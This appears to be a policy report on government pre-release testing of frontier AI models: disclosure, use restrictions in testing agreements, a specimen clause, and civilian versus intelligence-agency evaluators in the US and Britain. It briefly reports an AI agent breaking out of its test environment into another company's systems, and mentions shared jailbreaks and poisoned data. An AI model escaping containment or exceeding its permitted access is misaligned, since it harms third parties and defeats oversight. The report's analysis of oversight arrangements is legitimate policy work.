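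The proof software can itself have flaws. Trail of Bits reported in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) that it had forged a proof that Google's checking software accepted. Google has since patched the code. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown flaws in widely used proof systems, all now fixed. In September 2026 a forged withdrawal cost the payment system Payy about $1.9 million. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) traces that loss to a bug in the underlying proof system, not to Payy's own part, which was written correctly. An agency that relies on such a proof still needs somebody to examine the code behind it.

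### Who has to see the details

Security officials can object that a government should not base decisions on a conclusion it cannot check. A developer has a commercial interest in reporting that its model is safe enough to release. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* says that governments do not want to depend on companies' claims or on classified American assessments. UK AISI says that state evaluators have unique expertise in judging national security risks.

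This argument is strong against letting developers grade themselves, but weaker against tiering, which requires only that someone independent has full access. Most readers of the Kimi K3 assessment never ran the tests and rely on two governments' evaluators having done so. But an independent evaluator can still miss things. A router specialist at the NSA who read the tester's notes might recognise that the same weakness affects a military radio, which she could not learn from "14 of 20". Letting her request more detail in writing is a poor substitute for the notes, because she would not know there was anything to ask for.

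Defenders have an even stronger case for receiving detail, because they need it to fix weaknesses. Anthropic found that sustained work with government testers, including daily contact at critical times, uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did.

Developers can, however, give each other the details without sending them through a security agency. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to testimony to Congress by its director, Meserole (2026). All its members signed an agreement in March 2025, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as the first of its kind. It covers three subjects:

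- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model
- dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons, cyberattacks and acting autonomously.

Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop test datasets for prompts that could serve good or harmful ends in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum plans to share some material that is too sensitive to publish, and to build further channels, including to governments. It gives no figures for how much members have exchanged, so outsiders cannot tell whether these competitors hold back their most embarrassing failures.

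The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes voluntary government briefings in which a developer tells an agency about a new capability, an emerging threat or early results from its own attack tests. Together, these arrangements resemble tiered disclosure, in which jailbreaks go to the companies that can block them and officials receive a summary. They work less well for flaws in other people's products, because the makers of those products, such as router manufacturers, are not members of the Forum.

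### Whether a bare conclusion helps attackers

A conclusion can give clues to an attack method even when the method is withheld. Google tested this, more or less by accident, in 2026, after its researchers found a way for a future quantum computer to attack elliptic curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrencies, with about a tenth of the computing resources. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, explain that Google consulted the US government, then published the resources the attack would need with a zero-knowledge proof, but withheld the design. Google wanted others to be able to verify the danger without learning how to carry out the attack.

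*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) keeps its design hidden but publishes a hash that commits to it, and states that the design needs at most 1,175 qubits, the units of a quantum computer's memory, and 2.7 million of the most resource-intensive operations. About two months later André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published a comparable design in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). Ivezic (2026) reports in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that it needed 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million operations. By September an open competition had produced a version with 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million operations, according to *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), although the ways of counting differ somewhat.

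Craig Gidney, who found Google's original improvement, thinks the announcement helped. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he argues that declaring a secret attracts people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists can be enough for someone to find it. A criminal or a spy can also learn from the declaration whom to threaten. He now favours publishing such work openly. But Google's case makes a bare conclusion seem more revealing than it is, because the team had already published the key technique in a paper on a different algorithm, and Schrottenloher had read it.

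An operational unit that hears "this model can find login flaws in common routers" is in a similar position, especially if it has access to a comparable model. The delay may still be useful. Two months did little for cryptocurrency owners, who may need years to replace their cryptography, but it would give a router manufacturer that can ship a fix in three weeks time to protect at least the owners who update promptly. CAISI could gain more time by saying "network equipment" instead of "login flaws in common routers" until the fixes are out, but a hospital that received the vaguer warning would know there was a risk without knowing which device to disconnect.

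## Use restrictions in government AI testing agreements

After deciding what to hand over, a developer can still attach conditions, most obviously in the testing agreement. Outsiders know very little about whether current agreements contain any. NIST announced the American agreements in short notices, and the texts do not appear to be public.

### What the American notices reveal

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, which NIST called a memorandum of understanding. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes such memoranda as not legally binding. NIST said the purpose was joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks and how to reduce those risks. It also planned to work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to the two companies, which implies that some findings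 would be shared between the two countries from the start.

CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to match instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST mentioned this in its notice of May 5, 2026, which also announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, the stated aims had widened to include giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of "the state of international AI competition". If the agreements follow the notices, a condition limiting findings to "the purposes of this agreement" would allow more uses in 2026 than in 2024.

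The May notice describes the access that CAISI and evaluators from other agencies get, but mentions no limit on how they may use what they learn. That is weak evidence that no limit exists, since a press notice would rarely list such terms. The companies have added little. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes testing the company's models, assessing safeguards and reducing risks to national security and public safety, which are aims rather than restrictions on use.

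### The British texts

Britain has published more. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed public memoranda with three developers in 2025. All three are voluntary and not legally binding, and none limits what the government may do with findings.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has the shortest provision on testing, under which Anthropic and UK AISI continue their joint research on capabilities and security risks. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) proposes a new programme for sharing technical information and aims to "deepen knowledge across government", which is the opposite of a purpose limit. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) gives UK AISI priority technical access to the company's models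 and runs for 36 months. It requires the parties to follow privacy law and bars them from processing personal data without a separate agreement, but these restrictions would not protect information about a flaw in a router, which is not personal data.

Use limits may still exist outside the three memoranda. All three leave room for separate binding agreements, and a confidentiality contract could contain an unpublished use clause. UK AISI also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes as providing shared access to data and ideas.

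The British case also shows that an agreement naming a specific recipient can quickly go out of date. DSIT signed the memoranda, but the government's page for the AI Security Institute now lists the institute as part of the Cabinet Office. A clause that let only DSIT staff read the findings would now exclude the institute's testers.

### What Executive Order 14409 promises

Section 3(b)(ii) of the executive order comes closer to a use limit than any of the notices do. As printed in the Federal Register, it makes government access to a covered frontier model subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements".

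Developers can point to the word "use" when they seek limits on what agencies do with their models, but the order does not define "appropriate" or name anyone to judge it. An agency could therefore satisfy the requirement with a rule that it will use the model only to find and repair flaws, or with a rule that it may use the model for any lawful purpose. It is also unclear whether "use" belongs with the whole list or only with intellectual property, in which case the requirement might cover little more than patents and trade secrets. Wilson Sonsini and Jenner & Block both left the word out when they summarised the phrase for clients. In its WSGR Data Advisor, Wilson Sonsini advises developers to assess the scope of access and the available safeguards before they take part. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* calls the protections critical for developers who want to keep their models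 from spreading further.

The requirements also apply to access to the model, so an agency could argue that a tester's notes on 14 routers fall outside them. The order doesn't require anyone to delete notes or copies when the 30 days end. Limiting use to "the purposes of this order" would not help much, because the policy in section 1 includes cultivating "America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities", and a hacking tool is such a capability.

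Under section 5(c), which uses standard wording for executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, its agencies or its employees. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the NSA's power to collect foreign intelligence. Neither provision stops an agency from signing a separate contract that does create enforceable rights. Section 3(b) directs officials to design the framework "with AI developers", so a developer can ask for an enforceable clause restricting use, but the order does not supply one.

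### The unpublished framework

Section 3(b) ordered a voluntary framework that was supposed to provide the details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House said it had met the August 1 deadline but would not reveal what the framework contained or who had seen it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through it on August 4 with a group of companies that included Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

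The framework's public details come from people briefed on those meetings, who told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks and excludes open models. They said it does not clearly define either criterion. The government would keep the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who accesses them. Officials from several offices would share the review, and companies should submit models that are nearly ready for release.

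High-security storage and access logs protect against theft and leaks but not against misuse by an authorised reader, and none of these press accounts mentions a rule against such misuse. One reported term might amount to an information barrier. Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but did not say whose employees. If the phrase refers to government employees, fewer officials would see the model. But Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, read it as a limit on the company's own staff, which would not protect the developer.

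Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text of the government's AI testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August. It sued on September 1, as its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It did so despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the records. One is a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which the government withheld on grounds of national security, a 2015 law on cyber threat information, and the confidentiality of internal advice.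 Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have a model early. The framework was still secret in early November.

A seven-page document could easily include a use limit, but probably not separate terms for prompts, scores and software flaws, which individual agreements would have to provide. The secrecy matters less to the companies that attended the briefing than to smaller developers and university researchers, who have to decide whether to hand over a dangerous method without knowing what rules would apply to it.

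### Three legal forms

How much a use clause is worth depends partly on the kind of document that contains it.

| Form | Who has to obey it | Other agencies | What the developer can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually nobody, as a matter of law | Free to ignore it | Complain, or stop cooperating |
| Cooperative research and development agreement | The federal laboratory and its partner | Free to ignore it unless they also sign | End the work, use the agreement's dispute procedure, perhaps claim damages |
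| Contract | The company and the government, through the agency that signs | The signing agency can promise not to pass material on, but can rarely restrict another agency's own work | Claim damages; a court order to stop is unlikely |

A memorandum is quick to write and easy to change. Officials may follow it faithfully because they want the company to submit its next model for testing. But a new administration can drop it or ask for different terms, and the 2024 memoranda lasted less than two years in their original form.

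The cooperative agreement comes from a law that lets federal laboratories do joint research with outside partners. The laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but not money. The law bars it from disclosing trade secrets that its partner provides, and lets it withhold some joint results from public-records requests for up to five years. These rules govern disclosure, so a laboratory could obey them while another part of the government used the material. The law also normally gives the government a licence to use inventions from the joint work. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) reports that CAISI signed such an agreement with OpenMined, the nonprofit behind PySyft, for research on evaluations that keep models and test data confidential.

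A contract gives the developer its best chance in court, but mainly of winning money, because the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the United States, rarely orders an agency to act or to stop acting. Secrecy can block even a claim for money. In a 2011 dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood before the lawsuit because the contractors' defence depended on state secrets.

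The most useful remedy is to withdraw access, which the developer can do without a judge under any of the three forms. While the developer hosts the model, a clearly worded memorandum may protect the developer almost as well as a contract. That changes once the agency holds the router files, because the developer can't take them back. Withdrawing access may also harm the developer. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only", since the government had already used export controls against Anthropic's models.

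### A specimen clause

An effective clause has to settle at least eight things. In the wording below, "Findings" covers the invented CAISI tester's prompt and her 14 router files, but not the conclusion or the scores, which are too easy to remember and repeat.

| Term | Specimen wording | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | "Recipients may use the Findings only to assess the Model, improve its safeguards and get affected products repaired. They may not use them to enter any computer without its owner's permission." | The second sentence stops an agency from calling a break-in a test |
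| Named recipients | "CAISI may give each router file to that router's manufacturer and to CISA. Only the people in Annex A may read the prompt." | Replaces vague phrases such as "relevant agencies" |
| Onward transfer | "No recipient may pass on a Finding, in writing or in speech, to anyone who has not signed these terms." | Makes the limit travel with the material |
| Derivative use | "For 12 months after reading a Finding, nobody may do offensive work on network equipment." | Replaces an unanswerable question about memory with one about job assignments |
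| Retention | "Recipients delete each router file 90 days after its repair is available, and the prompt when testing ends." | Leaves less to steal or reuse |
| Audit | "CAISI logs every reading. An inspector with a security clearance, acceptable to both parties, checks the logs twice a year." | Lets somebody other than the agency look |
| Notice | "CAISI gives the Developer a list of all Findings, and reports any breach or outside request for them within three working days." | The developer cannot protect findings it has never heard of |
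| Remedy | "After a breach the Developer may suspend access at once. If an operational unit uses one of the 14 flaws, its agency must show the inspector that it learned of the flaw independently." | Gives the burden of proof to the side with the records |

The notice term matters because officials share their cyber assessments with developers only "as appropriate" under the executive order, so an agency may know things about a model that its developer does not.

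CAISI can't promise that the NSA will open its records to an inspector, however the inspection clause is worded. The NSA would have to sign the clause itself, or somebody with authority over both agencies, most plausibly the White House, would have to order it to comply.

### How an agency could get around it

The easiest way around the clause is to use a different agreement. The NSA could receive the same model under the executive order, run its own search and find the same 14 routers. This would not break any terms, because CAISI would not have passed anything on. To prevent this, a developer would need matching terms in every agreement that gives any part of the government access to the model, including ordinary sales.

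Joint testing creates another loophole. If an NSA employee takes part in CAISI's evaluation and sees the flaws herself, nobody has transferred a finding to her agency. The specimen still covers her, but only because its derivative-use term applies to anyone who reads a finding, regardless of employer. A clause that restricted "recipient agencies" would probably not cover her.

Conversation is harder to control. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November 2026 that officials at the center, by then renamed CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report gives no sign that they passed on findings about flaws or methods. But an informal briefing leaves no entry in a log, so an inspector who reads logs twice a year would not know about it. The specimen forbids passing on findings in speech mainly so that honest officials know they may not do it.

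Findings could also reach security agencies through allied governments. A clause that CAISI signs does not restrict UK AISI or GCHQ, which may have tested the same model. The Trump administration asked developers not to share unreleased models with UK AISI, then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in October in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Conner lists as an open question whether the framework rules out sharing with foreign governments. A developer that works with both CAISI and UK AISI would have to negotiate the clause twice, and probably also agree on what each may tell the other.

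### What it could cost defenders

Suppose criminals start using one of the login flaws against hospitals. CISA holds the router file and wants to warn every hospital that owns the router, along with the state governments and several allies, but none of them has signed the terms. Under a literal reading of the clause, CISA would have to wait while people lose access to medical records.

The specimen therefore needs an exception, for example: "If someone is exploiting a flaw, or it endangers a US government network, CAISI and CISA may tell anyone who needs the information for protection, and must inform the Developer within 24 hours." The exception also lets the NSA's defenders protect a Pentagon network before the manufacturer has a fix. It is easy to apply too broadly, because nearly every serious flaw endangers some government network. Keeping the ban on break-ins during an emergency would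 limit the resulting harm.

The 12-month restriction on offensive work could do more harm. If an NSA office has ten router specialists who help both defenders and operational units, and four of them read the files, the operational side loses 40% of its specialists for a year. A manager who expects this will keep the best specialists away from the files, and the defenders will get weaker advice. For a specific flaw, it would be better to end the restriction once most owners have installed the fix. The full year is easier to justify for the prompt, which stays useful for longer and which few people need to read.

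Deleting the files could also make later repairs harder to test. A manufacturer's first repair may not work, and CAISI would want the original file to test the second, so the inspector could keep one sealed copy of each file.

Defenders sometimes learn about an attack by breaking into the foreign server that the attackers are using. If that server sits behind one of the 14 routers, the NSA could use the flaw to get in and see which hospitals are next. The specimen forbids this because the server's owner has not given permission, and no change of wording would resolve this conflict with defensive work. A developer might accept that result, or might add an exception for intrusions meant to stop an attack in progress. With the exception, the developer would be relying on an operational unit's own account of why it broke in.

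### Why the government wants flexibility

NIST says the May 2026 agreements were drafted with the flexibility to respond quickly to advances in AI. This is a reasonable concern because a list of permitted purposes written in 2024 might have covered chemical weapons and ordinary hacking but not an AI agent breaking out of its test environment and into another company's systems, as happened in 2026. Officials would then have needed the developer's consent to show the evidence to the investigators who most needed it, and that developer might have been responsible for the incident.

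Uniform rules also make analysts' work easier. Five developers with CAISI agreements could negotiate five different clauses, and an analyst comparing their models would have to remember which terms applied to which file. She would probably share too little, out of caution, or stop checking the terms. A standard clause would avoid much of this, though each developer would lose some freedom to bargain.

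Another objection is that elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for intelligence operations. If the NSA needs a developer's consent to use a flaw in an adversary's network, a private firm has a veto over part of national defence. The objection is strongest when the developer can refuse for any reason. It is weaker when the government accepted the terms in advance in return for something it could not easily get otherwise, such as an unreleased model without safeguards. Governments accept limits of this kind when they license software or promise confidentiality to a source.

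The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that withholding the framework has been defended on the grounds of national security and because the document is still changing. Neither reason requires the terms themselves to be secret. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told the outlet that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. A use clause is among the parts that officials could publish. They would need to remove the 14 router names and the annex from the specimen, but an adversary would learn from the rest only that some American agencies have promised not to use certain findings for attack.

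## Placing AI evaluators in civilian or security agencies

A use clause matters less if the people who receive a finding have no authority to hack anyone. NIST employees, including those at CAISI, have no such authority. If the invented tester's 14 router files stay at CAISI, nobody there may use them to enter a foreign ministry's network, and an operational unit that wants them has to get them from CAISI. If the NSA runs the same test, the files are already at an agency that may lawfully use them for spying. Contract terms that forbid transfers between agencies, and logs that record them, then offer little protection because no transfer is needed.

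### What changes with the agency

The department that houses an evaluator also determines who can give its staff orders. CAISI's staff work for the commerce secretary and the NSA's for the defense secretary. Both secretaries answer to the president, so an evaluator can be civilian without being independent of the White House. A civilian department may also have its own secondary uses for a finding. Commerce, for example, runs the country's export controls, and its officials could respond to a worrying test result by restricting the developer's sales.

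Classifying a result protects an AI developer less than the developer might expect, because operational units have security clearances. Classification keeps the result from reporters, the router's manufacturer and most of the developer's own engineers, who lack clearances. Agencies also limit access to people who need the information for their jobs, but the agency itself usually decides who needs it.

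The case for a security agency rests mainly on what its people know. An NSA analyst may know which foreign groups are hunting for router flaws and what they can already do, so she can tell whether a model's new ability would add anything. A civilian tester with a clearance can get some of this threat intelligence from briefings, but the NSA has good reason to keep its best techniques secret, and a test that leaves them out may underestimate the model. AI companies worry about chemical and biological weapons as well as hacking, though, and *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) points out that the NSA doesn't specialise in those weapons.

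Pay gives neither civilian nor security agencies much of an advantage in hiring AI evaluators. Most federal salaries are capped at a little under $200,000 a year, far less than AI companies offer experienced researchers. CAISI has still recruited some of these researchers, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Some researchers like Christiano might refuse to work for a spy agency, or give up while waiting months for a security clearance.

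Habit also affects who receives a finding, because people without instructions send it to whoever they normally work with. For a CAISI tester that is the developer, while for an NSA tester it is more likely to be a colleague with a clearance.

### How the American arrangement changed in 2026

CAISI began 2026 as the industry's main point of contact for testing, but it had never worked apart from the security agencies. In November 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the founding members as experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. MeriTalk reported that they would develop evaluation methods and benchmarks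 together and attack models in joint exercises. NSA staff were therefore meant to help create evaluation methods, the kind of finding that purpose limits protect least effectively.

By April 2026, the NSA, a spy agency, and CAISI had Mythos Preview, the first version of Anthropic's hacking-capable model. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that CISA, which helps hospitals defend themselves against cyberattacks, did not have it.

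In the same month, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. A Commerce Department official told The Daily Signal only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Hiring a director straight from a company that CAISI evaluates would have been awkward under any president, but the episode also showed developers that the White House could change the leadership of a civilian evaluator within a week.

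On Friday, May 8, CAISI then took down its three-day-old announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Uren cites a Washington Post report that attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), the address produced an error message the following Monday and later redirected to CAISI's own site. The agreements themselves seem to have survived, since two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that CAISI was still testing models.

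The page disappeared during a dispute over who should evaluate AI. The national cyber director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, had proposed a large evaluation centre in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, Mythos had found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws, and national security officials argued that intelligence agencies, not a civilian standards body, must evaluate models with such abilities before release. Commerce officials objected, and one person described the dispute to Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku as a "knife fight" (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*).

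#### What section 3(a) gave the NSA

President Trump settled part of the dispute on June 2 with Executive Order 14409. The order does not mention the proposed centre. Section 3(a) requires the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. They must consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director.

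The section also requires them to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and adds that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". Read literally, this sentence lets the director set the threshold but leaves open who applies it to a particular model. It is usually read to mean that the director does both. Either way, NIST has a smaller role here than in building the benchmark. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials, but is not required to consult NIST.

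On the day the order came out, Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that developers can decline to hand over a model but can't refuse the label. He also said they can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind it, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that one official both sets the standard and judges models by it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

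The benchmark covers only hacking, so Section 3(a) does not move tests for chemical and biological risks, which in practice remain largely with CAISI and its taskforce.

#### CAISI's position at the end of the year

CAISI lost influence over the summer. On June 12 the Commerce Department's export control office told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CAISI appears to have tested the model only days earlier, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision, which emerged from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the department acted before the order's testing process could have started.

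Fall resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also become acting head of CAISI. The unit, by then renamed CAISSI, still had no permanent director in early November, when two former officials described the request that its staff report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the unit's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money.

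The money would help it. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's figure for 2026 is $15 million because it includes half of a two-year government loan. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write the unit into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would raise the unit's funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. A statute would make the unit harder to abolish, but would not by itself stop its findings from reaching the NSA. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense departments, partly because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and may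 be reluctant to report that a profitable product is dangerous. A move to the Defense Department would put the evaluator and the NSA under the same secretary.

The civilian unit still publishes guidance, both with the NSA and alone, despite the halt to its reports on individual models. On October 20 the unit, the NSA, CISA and others published ten practices for handling AI agents that take harmful actions their users did not intend, such as breaking into a system during a test. The NSA (2026) issued them through its own AI security centre. On November 24 the civilian unit released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to test for uplift, the extra ability that a model gives its user. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. As 2026 ends, the NSA's director makes the only formal decision that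 the order created, while the civilian unit has been testing with developers for longer.

### Britain's civilian institute and its intelligence contacts

UK AISI looks more securely civilian than CAISI. It has no espionage role and more than three times the staff. It also has more influence, although neither can order a company to do anything. In the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, Transformer found several vulnerability discoveries credited to UK AISI and none to CAISI.

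Its ties to intelligence are nonetheless close. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises British organisations on defending their networks. These contacts probably help the institute, for the same reasons that the NSA's knowledge would help CAISI. GCHQ can also use them to learn what the institute is finding without a formal transfer of documents.

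The NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through UK AISI, according to one sentence in an April 2026 Axios story on the NSA's use of the model. This is the most direct evidence that British intelligence benefits from the institute's access. Anthropic had restricted Mythos to about 40 organisations because it considered the model's offensive abilities too dangerous for wider release.

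"Access through" the institute could mean that GCHQ staff typed their own prompts into its account, asked its testers to run searches for them, or joined its team. The counterparts might have been the defensive staff of the National Cyber Security Centre. Axios did not report what they used the model for or whether Anthropic had agreed. If Anthropic had agreed, nobody broke a promise, and such access would not have broken any limit on use in the public memorandum between Anthropic and the British government.

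On any of these readings, putting the evaluator in a civilian department did not keep an intelligence agency away from the model. It may have helped the agency, because a company that hesitates to deal with an intelligence agency may readily give a safety institute a model with its safeguards off. The arrangement could also have protected Anthropic somewhat. If an agency has to go through the institute to use a model, the institute can log the agency's prompts, refuse some of them and keep its own findings in separate files. It is not public whether UK AISI did any of this. Civilian placement does not provide these protections, so a developer that wants them would have to ask for them in the testing agreement.

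The American case supports the same conclusion, since the NSA, as far as is publicly known, did not need CAISI to obtain Mythos. Current and former officials told The New York Times that the NSA was using the model to test the defences of US military networks. According to Defense One, they said the agency was also evaluating how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

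### Who should lead, and with which material

Hardly anyone in the public debate wants to exclude either civilian or security agencies. Defense One reported that even Representative Himes, who called the NSA the place "where our real computational brains are", wants the Commerce Department to have a role and agencies across the government to examine what the models can do. He asked for early access, which is a smaller demand than control of the tests.

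The proposal for a centre under the intelligence director went further. Before the order, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* judged that the administration preferred the intelligence agencies to lead. The best argument for this approach is that hacking ability is hard to judge without hackers, and most of the government's best hackers work in secret.

Supporters of civilian leadership worry about secrecy and accountability. An essay in Tech Policy Press objects to using an intelligence agency as evaluator, asks who will see its conclusions, and warns of lost trust at home and abroad. Foreign customers might well avoid a model that the NSA had for a month before they did. The Brennan Center wants Congress to act, since only Congress can create and fund an independent testing authority. It doubts that the existing civilian agencies can do the job. CISA has lost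 a third of its staff, and the Treasury Department, which the order gives a leading role, knows banking security but lacks the expertise to oversee AI risks across government.

Senator Budd wants both the NSA and CAISI involved. In his letter, he calls the NSA's expertise "world-class" and critical for dealing with foreign theft of AI technology and attempts to corrupt a model's training data. He wants CAISI to be a trusted partner for the companies and to publish research that others can build on. Uren similarly argues that intelligence agencies should take part wherever they have specialists but should not be in charge of the whole assessment.

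In the invented router test, the three positions would put the material in different places.

| Kind of material | Civilian agency leads | Intelligence agency leads | Both, with separate roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | CAISI can publish it, but may misjudge what adversaries can already do | Better informed, and probably classified | The NSA advises and CAISI publishes |
| Measurement | Outsiders can check how CAISI got 14 of 20 | Outsiders cannot check it, but developers cannot train a model to pass the test either | A secret test for hacking, more open ones for chemistry and biology |
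| Method | A few testers know the prompt | Operational colleagues may hear of it | Depends on whether NSA staff join the test |
| Specific flaws | Each file goes to the router's manufacturer | Officials first decide whether to report the flaw or keep it | CAISI reports them all, and the NSA sees those in networks it defends |
| Access to the model | The NSA has to ask the developer for its own | The NSA has it before release | Both have it, on terms that may differ |

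Civilian leadership does little to prevent offensive use of an evaluation's conclusions, because an operational unit gains so little from them. The better reason for civilian leadership is that it makes the conclusions more credible. An agency that wants a powerful model for its own operations has a conflict of interest in judging whether to delay the model's wider release, since a delay would leave the agency among the few users. There is no public evidence that this interest has influenced the NSA's judgment of a model, but with a classified benchmark, outsiders could not tell if it had.

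Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists addresses that problem by bringing in outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The arrangement would give the NSA's director a second opinion on measurements. It would not keep methods or flaws from operational units, because the Defense Department would choose the centres, and they already work for the agencies building the benchmark.

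Civilian leadership could help most by protecting test methods, but the taskforce undermines that protection. If an NSA specialist helps write the prompt that finds login flaws, she takes the idea back to her agency, whichever department ran the test. CAISI could ask her to advise on the test's design and leave before the model produces anything useful. That would protect the prompt's final wording and the router files, though she would still know the approach. It would also waste some of her skill, because an expert learns most about a model by watching it fail and suggesting what to try next.

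It matters who receives specific flaws first, because the NSA might have a use for an unrepaired flaw in a router and CAISI does not. But Section 2(d) of the order has the Treasury Department set up a clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director, to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair. If CAISI sends its 14 files there to speed up the fixes, the NSA may see them before the manufacturers have finished the repairs. The order has no rule on what the NSA may then do with them. A developer that insists on a civilian evaluator should therefore also ask whether the flaws will go through the clearinghouse.

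Whether the evaluator is in a civilian or a security agency makes the least difference to security agencies' access to models. Defense One reported that, under a national security directive of June 2026, intelligence and defence agencies were to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with the industry and get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Even if CAISI did the testing, the NSA could approach the developer separately. But the developer can negotiate which version the NSA gets, and a civilian evaluator makes it easier to restrict the version without safeguards to people who only do testing.

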